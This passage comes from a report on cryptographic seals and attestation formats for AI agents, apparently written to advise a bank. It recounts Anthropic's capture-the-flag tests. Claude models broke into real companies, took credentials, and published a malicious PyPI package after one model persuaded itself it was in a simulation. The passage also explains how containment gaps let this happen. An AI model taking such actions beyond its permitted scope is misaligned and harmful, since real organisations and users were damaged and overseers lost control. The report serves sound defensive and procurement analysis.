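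Nobody outside SPQR appears to have timed Aegis or attacked it. *KYA* (2026), a paper about a competing design, reports the 238 milliseconds as Aegis's claim. Comparing the two designs on paper, it calls Aegis's proofs a stronger foundation than the records in its own design, which use a secret-key hash called an HMAC. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key.

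### What a valid seal can preserve

A system can pass all six questions and still do harm. The policy may contain a bad rule, which the seal preserves. The model may ignore a sealed prompt. Or the system may act through a route that nobody thought to seal. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, involved elements of all three problems.

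The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden text. A partner company, Irregular, provided the test environment. In its own July 2026 account, Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. Neither company knew that the machines could reach the internet.

| Part of the set-up | What a seal would have done |
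|---|---|
| The machines could reach the internet | Exposed it, if both companies had sealed "no outside connections" and somebody had tested the connection |
| The prompt said that there was no internet access | Preserved a false statement |
| The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag | Preserved the gap |
| A fictional target had the same name as a real company's website | Preserved the coincidence |
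| The usual misuse filters and monitoring were off | Recorded that somebody had approved this |

The first row depends on what the companies would have sealed. If Irregular had hashed the actual network settings, with the connection open, every later check would have matched. The useful step would have been requiring two organisations with different beliefs about the network to sign one file describing it before that. A program inside the test machine could then have tried to reach an outside address before each run and stopped the test if it succeeded. Anthropic lists checking every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

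Sealing the prompt might have made matters worse by making a false sentence in it look like an approved fact. The models relied on that sentence. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, it found the real company with the same name, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic thinks the model probably wouldn't have gone to the internet at all if the prompt had said which systems were part of the exercise, but a digest can't reveal that the sealed prompt left this out.

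A digest of the prompt is also very little help in predicting what a model will do with it. In three incidents, models given the same false assurance responded differently to evidence against it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the machine's clock showed 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. The scenarios differed, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

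Mythos 5 also shows that an unsealed route can have many steps. To publish its package, the model needed an account at PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. The model failed to get money for a number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A check against a sealed list of tools would have passed throughout, because the model used an ordinary connection and websites open to anyone. A firewall that allowed traffic only to the test network would have stopped the model at the first step.

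*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a standard that covers this kind of failure. An outside issuer would grade an organisation at one of three levels in each of eight areas, from inventories of AI systems to incident response. At the highest level, "Adversarial-ready", the organisation must verify during every such test that network traffic stays within a declared list. At the two lower levels, it only has to record how it contains its tests. An organisation at the middle level could therefore have had all three incidents without breaking the containment rule, so a buyer should check a certificate's level as well as its name.

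Anthropic is the only source for these details of the incidents. It was arranging for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to examine the transcripts. Until an outside review appears, Anthropic's statement that its normal safeguards would have blocked these actions is its own judgement.

### How mature the formats are

People build these systems from mature parts. SHA-256, Ed25519 and measured boot have many independent implementations, and attackers have had years to look for faults in them. The formats that combine these parts into a seal for an AI system are much younger.

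| Format or system | Stage | What a buyer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | In use, most notably by NVIDIA | Evidence of how many users check the signatures |
| TRACE | Developer preview, governed by the Linux Foundation | A stable version 1.0 |
| Agent Manifest | Version 0.1, with alpha software | A stable format |
| Attested Governance Artifact | Published reference implementation | An independent pilot and an external security audit |
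| Aegis | Closed prototype | Source code and independent replication |
| AI Governance Verified | One person's draft, which expires in February 2027 | Adoption by a standards body and a public scoring method |

A second implementation is most valuable when different people write it from the specification alone, because their misreadings will reveal what is ambiguous. Attested Intelligence wrote all of its verifiers itself, so a misunderstanding in one could easily be in the others. The company describes its software as "before independent pilot validation" and tells evaluators to use made-up data on an isolated machine. It also says that a record of how a program was built is not a security audit.

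The company's list of known faults shows why a pilot matters. Up to version 3.6.4, the proxy that checks an agent's tool calls accepted unauthenticated connections from any machine that could reach it. Two clients that used the same request number could also receive each other's results. A buyer who tested only the cryptography would have missed both faults, since neither involves a broken signature or a wrong digest. The list shouldn't count against the company in a comparison with a vendor that publishes none, since that vendor may not have looked for faults.

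The draft standard needs the same scrutiny as the products. Hillier promises attestations that others can reconstruct but leaves out the scoring method, so an outsider couldn't repeat the calculation from the draft alone. Hillier also states that the standard doesn't address whether the AI system is correct or safe. The rule that nobody may issue an attestation for a system they built, integrated or operate is worth adopting whatever happens to the draft. Under that rule, SPQR couldn't certify Aegis, and ES&S couldn't have run the acceptance tests on its own voting machines.

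Because these formats are so new, the bank should put the details into its contract with the payments company. The contract can name the format and its version, the exact verifier program, the finance director's public key and the log that holds the reference values. It can also allow the bank's auditor to arrive unannounced once a quarter, change one setting in a test copy and see whether the agent starts.
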